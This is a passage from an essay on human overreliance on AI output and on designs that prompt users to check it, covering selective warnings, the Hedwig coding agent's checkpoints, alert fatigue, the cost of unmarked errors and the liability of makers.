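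Better estimates of uncertainty might lead to better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the AI's explanations reflected its actual confidence. A mark can show people where to look, but they also have to understand what they find there, and the medical questions were hard enough that some people searched carefully and still got them wrong.

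### Interrupting at the right moment

A warning that appears under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, which may be why general warnings have had so little effect. A more selective tool would interrupt only when something suggests a risk.

In 2024, Laban and colleagues designed a text editor that warns the writer when an AI's suggested edit introduces new information, helps her verify it, and keeps a record so that someone else can audit the text later. An edit that only fixes the grammar needn't trigger a warning. But warnings triggered by new information can miss harmful deletions, such as an edit that shortens a leaflet by removing the mention of a side effect.

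A tool could also respond to what the user does, for example by asking about a source whenever someone pastes in a whole paragraph without editing it. Liu and colleagues found that people who did this tended to let in more errors, but they analysed the pasting afterwards and didn't test whether asking about a source would help. People might also learn to change a word or two to avoid the question.

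Coding agents can stop and ask before a risky step. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers, most of them very experienced, for *Hedwig*. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single one at the end. Both findings are about preferences, and the forcing experiments suggest people don't always prefer what helps them catch errors.

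Hedwig, the agent Shukla and colleagues built, learns from the developer's earlier decisions when to stop and ask. For each proposed action, it evaluates 13 features, including the size of the change, its effect on security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. It then carries out the action, carries it out with a note for later review, or asks the developer first. Developers can also set fixed rules, such as never editing a certain folder.

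The researchers tested Hedwig with two simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive, on two tasks involving 11 file changes. An AI judge decided which changes each developer would want to review. The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which received each developer's preferences as written instructions.

| Simulated developer | Stops the judge wanted | Hedwig's stops | Claude Code's stops |
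|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both wanted |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig missed nothing that the cautious developer would have wanted to see, but it interrupted both developers unnecessarily. The test measured when the agent stops, but not whether a real developer would then notice a bug. Learning from approvals is also risky because if a developer approves changes without reading them, the agent may ask less often, just when the developer needs more prompting. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might reduce this problem.

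### When prompts become routine

People may stop reading a prompt they see all day. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing and reflection prompts in single sessions. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes on average, the one with animal articles 17 and the one with medical questions 24, so none of them can show whether a design still works after a month.

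Prompts to check an AI's answers could become less useful as the AI improves. Suppose a tool prompts the user to check 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 100 of the AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, the user sees 150 prompts, and 60 of them point to real errors. If the AI improves and only 10 answers are wrong, she still sees 105 prompts, but only six point to real errors, so she has much less reason to take each one seriously. To keep prompts worth reading, the tool has to become more selective as the AI improves.

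### Errors that the tool doesn't mark

A marker can also make unmarked text look safe. In Skitka's flight experiment, when an aid failed to report events, students using it missed far more of them than students without an aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) similarly asks whether AI systems that search programs for security flaws rely too much on another tool's assurance that the code is safe.

Whether a marker helps overall depends on how many of the errors it marks:

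detection rate = m × (share of marked errors caught) + (1 − m) × (share of unmarked errors caught)

Suppose people catch 50% of errors on their own. When a tool marks some of the errors, they catch 90% of the marked ones but only 20% of the unmarked ones. If the tool marks 60% of the errors, the overall detection rate rises to 62%. If it marks only 30%, the rate falls to 41%. With these numbers, the tool has to mark at least 43% of the errors to avoid lowering the detection rate. An experiment therefore needs to include errors that the tool fails to mark and count how many of these errors people catch.

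### Who should bear the burden

Some people object that the maker of a tool should be responsible for its mistakes instead of asking every user to look for them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people have limited time and mental capacity, so even someone who doesn't particularly trust an AI may use its output unchecked when a task is too demanding. A company can also fix a fault once for everyone, while its users would have to catch it thousands of times.

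Courts and tribunals have accepted part of this argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this, Blanchard and colleagues report, and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the airline's website gave the correct information elsewhere. Companies may also undermine their own warnings by advertising a tool as reliable. But the lawyers who filed invented cases remained responsible for checking them, whatever tool they had used.

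Makers of AI tools have a commercial reason to avoid friction, because people tend to prefer designs that demand less of them. They also can't solve the problem just by building a more accurate model, and they could miss it if they test only the model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources.
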